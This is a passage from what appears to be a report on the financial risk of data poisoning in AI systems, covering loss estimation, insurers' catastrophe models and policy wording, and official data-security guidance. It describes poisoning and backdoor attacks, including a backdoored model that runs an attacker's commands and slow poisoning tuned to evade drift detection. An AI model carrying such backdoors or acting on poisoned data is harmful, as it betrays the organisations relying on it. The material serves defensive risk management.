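*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) models criminals who tamper with the data behind a selection system so that it favours men over women. The data sits in a retrieval store, so this is closer to what this report calls retrieval poisoning. Enríquez assumed between one and ten attempts a year, most likely five, with small losses from lost productivity and an 80% chance of fines after each success. Over 1,000 simulated years, the mean annual loss was $55,884, with a tenth of years below $30,743 and a tenth above $87,879.

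The average annual loss can be calculated without a simulation. A common formula for the average of such a range is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6, which gives 5.2 attempts a year and about $10,800 per event. Nearly all the attempts succeed because the attackers in the model are much stronger than the defences, so multiplying the two figures gives an average loss of about $56,000 a year. The simulation adds the spread of losses, which shows that a year at one and a half times the average would not be unusual.

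The spread of yearly losses depends on how often events happen and how large they are, and Enríquez's scenario is nearly the opposite of the bank's. His company suffers several small events a year, so most years look alike. The bank has no events in 95% of years, so the 90th percentile of its yearly loss is zero. A manager who compared the two by that percentile would conclude that the bank faces no risk from poisoning, though its expected loss is more than four times that of Enríquez's company. For rare events, it is safer to report the chance that losses exceed a stated amount.

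Simulation also carries over any mistakes in the model's structure. FAIR assumes that its risk factors are independent, so a standard simulation would draw the success of an attack and the detection time separately. But criminals skilled enough to get past the bank's controls are probably also better at staying hidden, and a poisoning that ran for 180 days would take longer to investigate than one caught in 10. Both links make the worst losses larger than the model estimates. For instance, if the fixed costs rose to $4 million in the slowest case, the 1-in-100-year loss would be $11.2 million.

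### False precision

The obvious objection is that the $258,000 comes from multiplying guesses but looks like a fact. Nobody knows how often criminals will try this attack, and the estimate depends on the assumption that they will try it once every five years. A board member who sees the estimate on a slide next to an audited figure may well trust both equally.

The Open Group replies by distinguishing accuracy from precision. An estimate is accurate if its range contains the true value, and precise if the range is narrow. Analysts should put accuracy first and be only as precise as the decision requires. The standard's example is the wingspan of a Boeing 787. "Between 10 and 300 feet" is accurate but useless to somebody building a hangar, while "exactly 107 feet" is precise but wrong. On this view, false precision is a fault in how analysts report an estimate, and a wider range fixes it.

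Much of what FAIR's users publish breaks FAIR's own rule that a result should have no more significant digits than its least precise input. Under that rule, the bank should report about $300,000 or, better, a range from $26,000 to $500,000, and Enríquez's $55,884 should be about $60,000.

The reply is less convincing on whether anyone could check the range. The standard says that an estimate of earthquake damage to a data centre will prove accurate or inaccurate after one, five, ten or twenty years. But if the bank's estimate of 5% a year is right, it still has a 36% chance of seeing no event in 20 years, and by then it will have replaced the detector several times. Analysts can practise on questions with known answers, such as wingspans, and learn to set ranges that reflect their uncertainty. That skill may not carry over to predicting the behaviour of criminals who have hardly begun to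 use a technique.

The usual alternative is a label such as "medium", which rests on the same guess without showing it. People can mean different things by "medium", and it can't be used in calculations. On an example scale from The Open Group that converts yearly losses into labels, the scenario is "low" at a frequency of 0.005, "moderate" at 0.05 and "high" at 0.26. A heat map would show only one colour, so readers wouldn't know that the colour depended entirely on a disputed frequency.

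When analysts disagree about an input, the standard suggests running the analysis with both values to see whether the result changes much. Suppose one of the bank's analysts puts the chance of poisoning at 0.5% a year and another puts it at 5%. The limit on new accounts would save about $15,000 a year under the first estimate and $155,000 under the second. If the limit costs $10,000, it is worth buying under either estimate. If it costs $100,000, it is worth buying only under the second, so the next step is to find better evidence, starting with a search of the bank's own training data for clusters of new accounts that pay one another in the same unusual way.

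## How insurers model poisoning and whether policies cover it

A bank needs to know what one poisoned fraud detector would cost. Its insurer has a thousand other clients and also needs to know how many of them would claim because of the same event. Insurers call the risk of many claims from one event accumulation risk, and it can ruin an insurer even if it has priced every policy correctly.

### Twenty claims or a thousand

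Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 2% chance a year of a poisoning loss that costs the insurer $1 million. The insurer should expect 20 claims a year, costing $20 million in total. If each loss comes from the client's own data, the losses are independent, and in 99 years out of 100 the insurer will get no more than 31 claims, so it can set a premium and hold a modest reserve.

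Now suppose all 1,000 clients rent the same language model, and the losses come from poisoning of that model. Claims still average $20 million a year, but there are none in 98 years out of 100, and in each of the other two all 1,000 clients claim, for a total of $1 billion.

Most real portfolios fall somewhere in between. If n companies each have a probability p of a loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of claims is

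√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

For the insurer above, the standard deviation is 4.4 claims if losses are uncorrelated and about 15 if the correlation is only 0.01. An insurer normally reduces its uncertainty by selling more policies. With independent losses, going from 1,000 policies to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation from 22% of the expected number of claims to 7%. At a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation never falls below 70% of the expected number, however many policies the insurer sells.

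Shared losses can be erratic. The insurer Resilience reports in *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) that incidents at clients' vendors caused 81.5% of its losses in the first half of 2024 and 2.3% in the first half of 2026. Resilience attributes the drop to the kind of vendor incident that happened to occur, and thinks the underlying exposure hasn't changed. An insurer that based its prices on the first half of 2026 alone would charge almost nothing for vendor failure.

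### Two entries for poisoning

CyberCube sells catastrophe models, software that insurers use to estimate their losses from very large cyber events. Its 2026 framework for AI, *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), describes four dimensions through which AI affects insured losses. "Information" refers to legal trouble from a model's design, such as training on copyrighted books. "Intelligence" refers to bad outputs and decisions, and "tactics" refers to the use of AI to cause harm. "Technology stack" refers to AI as a single point of failure, a shared technology whose failure disrupts many companies at once.

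From these dimensions they built six families of events.

| Event family | Dimension | What goes wrong | Poisoning listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Media, regulatory and protected information | Information | The model's design breaks the law or infringes rights | No |
| 2. Output generation failure | Intelligence | AI gives a person bad information | No |
| 3. Automated decision failure | Intelligence | AI makes a bad decision itself | No |
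| 4. Physical perils | Intelligence and tactics | A bad decision injures people or damages property | No |
| 5. Adversarial exploitation | Tactics | Attackers use AI or exploit it | Poisoning of data or training |
| 6. Supply chain and dependency failure | Technology stack | Shared AI fails, or somebody compromises or withdraws it | Poisoning of a foundation model |

The bank's fraud detector belongs in family 5, because the criminals attacked one company's data. Family 6 would include a backdoor in a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many companies build their own services. Family 5 corresponds to the first calculation above, where losses are independent, and family 6 to the second, where the loss is shared.

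Real cases may be harder to classify. In the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues, one trigger was a file path containing the name of a target company. An attacker who planted that trigger in a widely used model would compromise a shared technology, but the thefts would happen at one company. Conversely, poisoned data from one supplier can harm twenty banks that each train their own detector on it.

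An insurer may also fail to recognise a poisoning. If a lender's model approves bad loans, the insurer first sees an automated decision failure (family 3) and might never learn that somebody had altered the repayment data. Laux and colleagues acknowledge that AI makes it harder to tell malicious acts from accidental ones, a distinction on which many cyber policies depend.

The framework classifies events but gives no frequency or cost for them. None of the example incidents in families 5 and 6 is a poisoning. They include a deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million and a ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish.

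The only example in family 6 is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, under pressure from the US government. The model returned on July 1. Few companies could have depended on a three-day-old model, so the episode was a mild test. But a developer that found a serious backdoor in an established model might have to withdraw it just as suddenly, and every customer would lose the service, including those the attack had not affected.

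### What an insurer can't see from outside

Guy Carpenter's *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities* describes three main parts of CyberCube's catastrophe models: frequency (how often an event happens), footprint (which companies it affects) and severity (how much each one loses). Nobody has frequency data for a poisoned foundation model, and the footprint is nearly as hard to estimate.

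Insurers often scan a client's internet-facing systems before offering a policy. Laux and colleagues write that such a scan can show that "XYZ Company uses Claude", but can't easily show what the company uses it for. The scan also misses which other systems the model can reach and whether the AI has replaced staff or helps them.

This gap can change the estimated loss several times over. Suppose a scan finds that 400 of an insurer's 1,000 clients use a certain model, and the model has a backdoor that makes it run an attacker's commands. If the backdoor would cost each affected client $2 million, the estimated loss is $800 million. But a model that only drafts emails can't run commands. If only 100 of the 400 clients let the model run commands, the loss is at most $200 million. If the backdoor is also triggered only by one company's name, the loss is $2 million.

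All 400 clients might have to switch the model off once the news broke, whether or not the attack had harmed them. If each lost $50,000 a day for ten days, that would add $200 million in losses, as much as the attack itself caused in the second case.

Laux and colleagues expect even honest answers from clients to be incomplete and soon out of date, and would like insurers to observe clients' systems from inside, with their consent. Both sides are reluctant, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, because clients fear that an insurer will use the information against them in a dispute, and insurers fear liability if they find a weakness and do nothing. The problem predates AI, and Pain and Romanosky (2026) report in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that most insurers still struggle to assess ordinary cyber risks because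 they can see so little of their clients' security.

Insurers could narrow the footprint of a poisoning event considerably by asking each client which version of the model it runs, what the model can do without a person's approval, and how many days the client would need to switch to another model. The client will also need these answers for its own incident plan.

### An old risk made worse, or a new one

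CyberCube's briefing for early 2026 found that insurers currently treat AI as a risk multiplier rather than a separate class of risk (Insurance Times, 2026). On this view, AI makes phishing more convincing and attacks faster, so an insurer can account for it by raising its existing estimates for fraud and ransomware. Chubb says in *Managing the velocity of risk* that AI "acts as a multiplier across existing perils" and doesn't create entirely new categories of claims.

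The insurer Resilience traced none of its claims losses in the first half of 2026 to an AI-specific method of attack. But the share of its losses from phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud, which AI makes easier, grew from 17.7% to 85.3% in two years.

A multiplier model multiplies past claims by a factor, so if there are no past poisoning claims, it estimates no poisoning losses. Poisoning appears in the model only when it leads to a loss that insurers already count. For example, if a backdoored agent lets in ransomware, the insurer records a ransomware claim. This may do little harm as long as poisoning is rare and strikes companies separately, but the model would leave out the risk of a poisoned foundation model shared by many companies.

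Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, took a different view in August 2024. Its analysts and colleagues at Marsh McLennan named AI vendors as possible single points of failure, because compromising a vendor's model could affect every customer that used it. They also pointed to the large stores of training data that AI companies keep in one place, and to AI in security tools, where an error could spread as the faulty CrowdStrike update had.

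By spring 2025 Guy Carpenter's analysts sounded less worried. At an actuaries' meeting in Toronto, they argued that AI alone doesn't create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modellers. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that CyberCube and Cyence, another modelling firm, agreed. The reason was that too few companies used AI for work that brought in much of their revenue.

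The two positions are compatible, because a compromised model can hurt all of its customers without hurting them badly enough to count as a catastrophe. In early 2025 that was probably true for most companies, but it becomes less convincing as companies hand over payments and customer service to AI. CyberCube has since changed its approach, and its 2026 framework treats shared AI as a separate dimension. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* says that model providers could become shared points of failure that insurers would have to model explicitly.

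If the 2025 view is right, a poisoned model is a kind of tainted software. Matthew Berninger of Marsh McLennan compared downloading a model with a backdoor to bringing a bug into your house. An insurer could then adapt its existing scenario for a corrupted software update, with a longer repair time because a backdoor is harder to remove than an ordinary software flaw.

Some academics think cyber losses have a natural ceiling because victims can reverse the damage. At the same meeting, Jess Fung of Guy Carpenter doubted that this holds for language models, citing a false murder story about a Norwegian man that OpenAI could apparently block but not erase. But a customer can often switch to a rival's model within days, which limits the loss even if nobody repairs the first one.

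If the 2024 view is right, the insurer needs a separate scenario for poisoning, even if it considers that scenario very unlikely. If the $800 million case above has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $800,000 a year, or $2,000 for each of the 400 clients. The insurer can easily add that to premiums, but holding enough capital to pay $800 million in a single year is much harder. A multiplier on ransomware would not capture either the expected loss or the capital needed.

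### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance products

Some insurers are adding AI cover to their policies, while others are removing it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats against 26 insurance items: 14 products that claim to cover AI, six existing types of policy such as cyber and crime, and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative (the product expressly covers the threat), silent (it neither covers nor excludes the threat), excluded, or no public position. They discussed their disagreements and used the more cautious code where they still disagreed.

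About two-thirds of the combinations had no public position. Of the other 461, the researchers coded 52.7% as affirmative, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded. Poisoning had eight affirmative codes, and only two threats had more. The products included AI policies from Armilla, AIUC and Testudo, a performance guarantee from Munich Re, and additions to cyber policies from Coalition and AXA XL.

The researchers coded related threats separately, and their full matrix shows fewer insurers claiming to cover the shared ones.

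| Threat | Affirmative codes |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 8 |
| Poisoning of a retrieval store | 6 |
| Memory poisoning | 6 |
| Compromised foundation model | 4 |
| Many companies' dependence on a few foundation models | 0 |

These counts are upper limits because the study treats a threat as covered if an insurer's product page names it or uses wording broad enough to include it, whatever the contract says. For example, Coalition (2024) announced an AI endorsement that extended cover to an "AI security event", in which AI causes a failure of computer systems' security. A claims handler could reasonably argue that a poisoned fraud detector that approves bad payments has not caused such a failure.

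The number of products is also a weak indicator of how often a threat causes losses. In a companion paper, the team compared its list with 3,054 public AI incidents. It found seven affirmative codes but no recorded incident for model drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as the world changes. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three codes.

Leung and colleagues place poisoning in their most insurable tier, where losses are largely random, independent, limited in size, and possible to estimate. They did not score poisoning separately on these criteria, and it is doubtful that its losses can be estimated well. The annual rate suggested earlier for poisoning of a company's own models ranges from 0.5% to 10%. If the true rate were 10%, an insurer that priced for 0.5% would collect a twentieth of what it needed to cover claims.

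The independence assumption fails completely for the last threat in the table, which the researchers consider the only truly new insurance problem in their list. They compare six ways to deal with it, including promises by AI developers to pay certain legal claims, shared insurance pools, and a government guarantee. Two of these face particular difficulties with poisoning.

One way for companies to reduce the risk is to rely on more than one AI developer. This works well against an outage but less well against poisoned public web pages, because several developers train on the same pages and the poison could end up in all their models.

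The other is a catastrophe bond, through which investors take on the loss if a defined event occurs. Leung and colleagues suggest triggers such as an outage or a suspension of the model. A poisoned model can stay online and do damage for months without either happening, so the bond might pay out only when the developer suspended the model.

### Cover that mentions poisoning by name

The clearest wording is in an endorsement (an addition that changes a policy's terms) that AXA XL introduced in October 2024 for clients that develop their own generative AI (AXA XL, 2024). It lists data poisoning first among three risks and describes it as "manipulating or contaminating the training data, not just the client's data". The words "not just the client's data" are valuable because they appear to include a public dataset that somebody poisoned before the client downloaded it. The announcement also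 mentions the cost of cleaning up data and the risk of lawsuits.

The endorsement does not cover risks from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks*. AXA XL's product sheet, *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, states that actual cover depends on the policy form. The endorsement still fills a gap for developers, because cyber policies had traditionally excluded the development of generative models, as Reed Smith's *Insurers explore new AI coverage options* explains.

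A software firm that trains a medical chatbot on web text would be a natural customer. The bank probably wouldn't qualify, because its detector scores payments and doesn't generate anything. The food manufacturer with the misled purchasing assistant would have trouble qualifying because it rents the assistant and the brochure never entered any training data.

Other products cover poisoning only indirectly. QBE (2025) launched cover for "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen credentials to get into a company's cloud-hosted language model and run up its bill. The cover also pays for retraining compromised models, according to Insurance Business' *QBE North America rolls out AI-specific cyber coverage*. In April 2026 Life Insurance International reported, citing the Financial Times, that QBE would pay only about $250,000 for LLMjacking under a $5 million policy. Such a cap on one type of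 loss is called a sub-limit. It wouldn't cover all of the bank's $400,000 retraining cost, and poisoning without stolen credentials wouldn't qualify at all.

A performance guarantee pays when a model falls short of an agreed standard, so a claim doesn't depend on identifying an attacker. Mosaic and Munich Re offer developers and vendors up to 15 million dollars or euros against defined performance failures, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). Whether such a guarantee covers poisoning depends on the standard chosen. Targeted poisoning hardly changes overall accuracy, so a guarantee of 98% accuracy might never pay. For a fraud detector, a guarantee on the share of fraud it misses would be much more useful.

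Chaucer and Armilla sell a pair of policies with agreed rules for dividing losses between them. Chaucer's covers cyber events and technology services, while Armilla's covers liability for the behaviour of AI models where no cyber event has occurred. Poisoning could fall under either policy, depending on how it is done. A hacker who alters a training table has caused a cyber event, but criminals who mislead a detector with ordinary payments arguably haven't. The rules should at least stop each insurer from claiming that the other must cover the loss.

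In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, more than 90% of businesses thought they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Whether an extra 10% would be enough to cover poisoning depends on how often it happens. Suppose the bank pays $500,000 a year for cyber insurance (an invented figure) and would pay another $50,000 to cover poisoning. At the central estimate of 2% a year, its expected loss is $103,000, so the insurer would lose money. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $26,000, and the insurer would make a good profit. The survey also found more interest among companies that use generative AI heavily or have already had serious incidents, so the companies that buy this cover are likely to be worse risks than average.

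### Exclusions and silence

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries and property damage that a business causes to others. Fenwick's *The End of Silent AI* says the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The exclusion is optional, but Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) tells policyholders to expect potentially widespread use. It would matter to a clinic whose poisoned chatbot talked a patient out of a vaccine, but not to the bank, because the bank lost money without injuring anyone.

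The insurer Berkley has gone much further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. It bars claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. It also bars claims over a policyholder's failure to spot others' AI-generated content, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Policyholder Pulse notes that Berkley defines AI broadly, starting from "any machine-based system" that works towards explicit or implicit objectives. That would almost certainly include a fraud detector or a credit model.

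A definition this wide can remove cover that a company has relied on for years. Banks, for example, have long used statistical models to detect fraud. National Law Review's *Defining Artificial Intelligence for Cyber and Data Privacy Insurance* (2025) notes that machine learning includes methods as simple as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Before signing an absolute exclusion, a company should list every system that might count as AI.

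Some of these exclusions may never appear in a policy. Insurers have to file exclusions with state regulators before using them, and Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* reports that several insurers have no current plans to use the ones they filed. Once they have filed an exclusion, though, they can add it at a later renewal, perhaps at short notice.

Most existing policies don't mention AI. The AI-related losses they might cover are called silent AI exposure, after the "silent cyber" problem of the previous decade. In 2017, the NotPetya malware caused losses under ordinary policies written without cyberattacks in mind. The Lloyd's insurance market then required its members to state whether their policies covered or excluded cyber losses.

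Policies that are silent on AI, neither explicitly covering nor excluding it, hurt both sides. Ropes & Gray point out that a company may count on cover that its insurer later disputes, or never file a claim that the insurer would have had to pay. Insurers, meanwhile, carry a risk they haven't priced. Laux and colleagues give insurers an empty grid of the six event families against eleven types of policy, from cyber to standalone AI cover, and ask them to mark each square as covered, silent or excluded. They expect insurers to exclude AI from some policies, confirm cover in others, often with sub-limits, and consider separate AI policies for the remaining risks.

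A company can fill in the same grid for its own policies. The grid needs at least two rows for poisoning, because cover for an attack on the company's own data may not extend to a flaw in a model it rents.

### The bank files a claim

In the middle case of the bank's estimate, the poisoning runs for 60 days and costs $4.8 million. Half of that is stolen money that the bank refunds to customers, and the rest is the cost of responding.

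The bank would try its cyber policy first. Such policies typically cover unauthorised access or changes to a company's data or systems. But the criminals opened ordinary accounts and made real payments. They didn't break into anything, and every record they added to the training data was accurate. An insurer could refuse the whole claim on that basis.

The bank would have a stronger claim if a hacker had altered the records instead, but Reed Smith's *Navigating cyber risk* describes three obstacles that would remain. The insurer might argue that a training dataset isn't "data" or part of a "system" as the policy defines those words. The bank might be unable to prove that an attack rather than a malfunction caused the loss. And if an employee made the changes, the policy might exclude the acts of insiders, whose access makes them well placed to poison data.

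The bank can deal with much of this before signing. Reed Smith's lawyers recommend an endorsement that names training datasets as covered assets, regular checks that would reveal tampering, and an exception for malicious insiders. Because automated attacks can go unnoticed for long periods, they also advise that the reporting period start when the company becomes aware of the incident. That makes just as much sense for a poisoning that nobody notices for 60 days.

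Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when somebody claims against a company for mistakes in its services. The bank refunded its customers promptly, so they have no reason to sue, and the $4.8 million is the bank's own loss. Laux and colleagues warn of this gap in cover when a company's AI harms only the company itself. If the bank had refused the refunds and customers had sued, the policy might have applied, unless it contained an exclusion like Berkley's.

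A bank that rents its detector could claim against the vendor, and the vendor could claim on its own technology liability insurance. The vendor would probably reply that the detector had learned correctly from the payments the bank supplied, which is true and would weaken the bank's claim.

Crime insurance covers stolen money, so it is the type of policy most likely to pay for the $2.4 million in refunds. The closest precedent involves the payments company InComm, which sold prepaid "chits" that customers redeemed by phone to load money onto debit cards. Fraudsters discovered that if they made two calls at the same time, one would transfer the money while the other reset the chit, letting them use it again. Over seven months, InComm's automated system processed 25,553 fraudulent redemptions worth $11.4 million, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms No Coverage Under Computer Fraud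 Provision of Insurance Policy*.

InComm's policy covered losses "resulting directly" from computer fraud. In 2018 a US appeals court held that "directly" means "straightaway, immediately, and without intervention or interruption", so InComm recovered nothing. Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *Know What's Covered* summarises the rule as meaning that the policy doesn't cover a loss if a sequence of events separates it from the fraud. Poisoning involves a long sequence of events, in which the criminals plant payments, the bank marks them as harmless, the detector retrains, the thefts begin, and the bank refunds its customers.

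The bank's best answer is to base its claim on the thefts rather than the poisoning. Each theft was an account takeover in which a criminal used a computer to transfer a customer's money, and the money left at once. The poisoning only explains why a safeguard failed to stop it. In 2019 the same court sided with a company that had wired money after a phishing email, finding that the loss did result directly from the fraudulent instruction. Simpson Thacher's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Crime Policy Covers Email Phishing Scheme* (2019) notes that Georgia law governed both cases, so the outcome is hard to predict even within one state. The insurer could still argue that the bank's own loss came later, when it refunded its customers.

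| Cost | Amount | Most promising policy | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds for missed fraud | $2.4 million | Crime | Too many steps between the fraud and the loss |
| Investigation | $0.5 million | Cyber | Nobody broke in |
| Retraining and testing | $0.4 million | Cyber | Nobody altered or damaged any data |
| Manual review | $1.5 million | Cyber | The bank chose to switch the detector off |

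The two claims weaken each other. The bank has to stress that criminals corrupted its detector over several weeks to recover the costs of investigation and retraining, but it has to present a series of simple, immediate thefts to recover the refunds. Both accounts are accurate, but an insurer that sells the bank both policies will compare them. The bank should budget for the full $4.8 million until its insurers confirm in writing how they would treat such a case.

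## Government guidance and company governance of AI data

An insurer may refuse to cover a bank's losses from a poisoned fraud detector, so the bank has to rely mostly on its own controls. The NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, published the most direct official advice on those controls in May 2025, jointly with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain (NSA, 2025). The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

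### Three risk areas

The agencies' first risk area is the data supply chain, meaning data that a company gets from others. It includes the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks that Carlini and colleagues studied. The agencies suggest that sites counter the Wikipedia attack by copying their pages in random order or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them.

The agencies offer less guidance on text crawled from the open web, where nobody curates the pages and no original version exists for comparison. One idea is to accept an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. This makes an attack harder, but a project like Poison Fountain already supplies many websites with poisoned data from one source. The agencies advise companies that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now. A company that rents a language model can hardly follow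 this advice, because the developer has usually trained the model on such data already.

The second area is maliciously modified data. The agencies include poisoning here, along with missing documentation, statistical bias and accidental duplicates, none of which requires an attacker. This grouping suits a data team, which has to fix bad records whatever their cause, but not a planner who is counting attacks.

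The third area, data drift, is the gradual change that makes live data differ from the data a model learned from. For example, a merger might change which files employees open, causing a security model to mistake ordinary work for an intrusion. As a rule of thumb, the agencies treat a slow decline as a sign of drift and an abrupt change as a sign of poisoning.

An attacker can defeat this rule by working slowly. Suppose the criminals at the bank plant 100 harmless payments a week instead of 2,000 at once. The detector's score for their pattern starts at 4.8% and never falls by more than about 0.4 percentage points in a week, yet it drops below the 3% threshold in the seventh week. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft guide by NIST staff and colleagues (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar attack, in which an intruder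 keeps setting off a network monitor's alarm without doing any harm. Because the monitor learns from daily activity, it eventually treats the behaviour as a false alarm and stops reporting it.

### The same checks at every retraining

The agencies also go through the six stages of an AI system's life that NIST uses in its AI risk framework.

| Stage | Main data security work | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
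| Plan and design | Model the threats and build in protection | Supply chain |
| Collect and process data | Check origin and integrity, limit access | Supply chain, malicious changes |
| Build and use the model | Protect the data and the training environment | Supply chain, malicious changes |
| Verify and validate | Test the model, including with simulated attacks | Supply chain, malicious changes |
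| Deploy and use | Control access, watch for odd behaviour | All three |
| Operate and monitor | Repeat risk assessments and audits, plan for incidents | All three |

For many companies, the steps in the table repeat. NSA and its partners want a new round of verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. The bank retrains its detector every week, so it would need 52 rounds a year, and most of the checks would have to run automatically. If it validated the detector only once a year, it would put 51 versions into service unchecked.

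### What each control would miss

The agencies list ten practices, but not all of them help against poisoning. Encryption, secure deletion and masking of personal details mainly keep data secret. If an employee with permission to edit the loan table changes "defaulted" to "repaid", the system encrypts the false entry just as it would the true one. Decentralised training, a privacy technique, may even make poisoning harder to find. Each site keeps its own records and shares only what its model has learned, so nobody at the centre can inspect the records.

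**Provenance records** log where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The agencies recommend keeping them in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them. The ledger would correctly show that the bank's 2,000 planted payments came from its own customers, so it wouldn't keep them out of the training data. Once an analyst suspects the 100 accounts, though, they can search the ledger to find every record those accounts contributed.

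**Hashes** are the digital fingerprints that Carlini and colleagues proposed for public datasets. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash, so a hash check can reveal tampering. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, tested hash checks on the files of an open language model. They altered one byte in one file, and the check stopped the model from loading. But a hash only proves that the data hasn't changed since the hash was calculated. If a contributor had poisoned the spam dataset in CISA's exercise before the maintainers calculated its hash, every download would have passed the check.

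**Digital signatures** link a dataset's hash to the person who signed it. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who approved that exact version. The agencies want whoever changes a dataset to sign the change, and they advise aborting a training run if the database fails its certificate check. Signatures stop an outsider from passing off an altered file as official. A dishonest employee can still sign a bad change, though the risk of being identified may deter him.

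**Access limits** reduce the number of people who can edit training data. They work best when a second person must approve bulk changes. The dishonest employee at the lender would then have to find an accomplice or fool a colleague. Access limits don't restrict customers, whose ordinary behaviour becomes data without anyone granting them access.

**Anomaly checks** look for records that differ statistically from the rest, so that staff can remove them before training. The criminals' 2,000 payments are 0.02% of the bank's 10 million, too few to move any overall average, but they almost triple the count within their own pattern, from 1,050 to 3,050. A program that counted payments in each of 10,000 patterns should detect the increase. But if even one pattern in 1,000 tripled for innocent reasons, such as a concert or a new payment app, analysts would also have ten false alarms to investigate.

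These five controls perform very differently against four attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Hashes and signatures | Access limits | Anomaly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee relabels 500 loans | May identify him | Good, with a second approver | Good, if they compare brokers |
| A contributor poisons an open dataset before release | No help | No help to the downloader | Possible, if the trigger repeats |
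| An attacker buys an expired domain and swaps the images | Good, if the curator published hashes | No help | Uncertain |
| Criminals make 2,000 ordinary payments | No help | No help | Good, but only within narrow patterns |

**Trusted copies** limit the damage when other defences fail. Megas and colleagues recommend protected and regularly tested backups of clean training data, approved model versions and configuration files. A copy helps only if it was made before the poisoning began. In the bank's loss estimate, one attack in five runs for 180 days, so a bank that deletes copies after 90 days would have no clean one left in those cases. Returning to an old version also discards the detector's later training on new kinds of fraud. If provenance records identify the planted payments, the bank can remove them from the current data and retrain, which loses much less.

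The agencies also recommend adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. They wrote this five months before the 250-document experiment, in which extra clean text did little to weaken a backdoor. The advice works better for the bank. If it had twice as much history for the pattern, with 100 frauds among 2,100 payments, the criminals would need to plant at least 1,234 payments instead of 617. This is probably because the bank's extra records include real frauds, which contradict the poison.

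NSA and its partners call the filtering of web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical. They also warn that reviewers may miss subtle edits that look valid to a person but affect what a machine learns.

### An inventory with one extra question

A company can't apply these controls to a model it has forgotten about. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks and insurers there, will expect them to keep an inventory of their AI. The inventory should list approved uses, training data and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Megas and colleagues suggest also listing software connections, access keys, agents and permissions. They warn that AI features inside purchased software are hard to identify.

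For poisoning, the most useful extra column would list who outside the company can influence what each model learns or reads. For the bank's detector, that is anyone with an account, while for a sales forecast that learns from an internal table, it might be nobody. A company with 60 models might find that only eight learn from outsiders, and could start with those.

The inventory should also record how often each model retrains and the date of its oldest trusted copy. Collecting these details takes minutes before an incident and much longer during one.

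### Who owns the risk

Three teams could reasonably be put in charge of managing the risk of data poisoning. Security staff deal with attackers, control access and run incident response. Data staff know what a normal record looks like and can correct a bad one. Banks also have model-risk teams, which are independent of the people who build models, test a model before it is used and can refuse to approve it.

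At the bank, all three teams could do their usual work properly and still miss the attack. Security would find no break-in, the data team would find every record accurate, and the model-risk team would find overall accuracy almost unchanged. Making any one team responsible for the whole problem would leave part of it unmonitored.

Financial supervisors discourage creating a separate AI department to resolve the dispute, though they don't settle it themselves. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) tells its examiners not to treat AI as a distinct risk category, because AI changes risks that banks already manage, such as credit and operational risk. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS will accept existing governance structures if they provide adequate oversight and coordination.

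US model-risk guidance doesn't cover every AI system either. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the federal agencies' revised guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore covers the fraud detector but not an assistant that reads suppliers' brochures. A bank that relied on it to assign poisoning to its model-risk team could leave no one responsible for the assistant.

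As with the purchasing assistant, the department that takes the loss should own the risk. Here the owner is the head of fraud, who can weigh a control's cost against the money it saves. The data team can check records, the security team can investigate suspicious accounts, and the model risk team can test whether these checks and investigations work. One named person also needs the authority to restore an earlier version of the detector at night or on a weekend without calling a meeting.

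### A sample entry in the risk register

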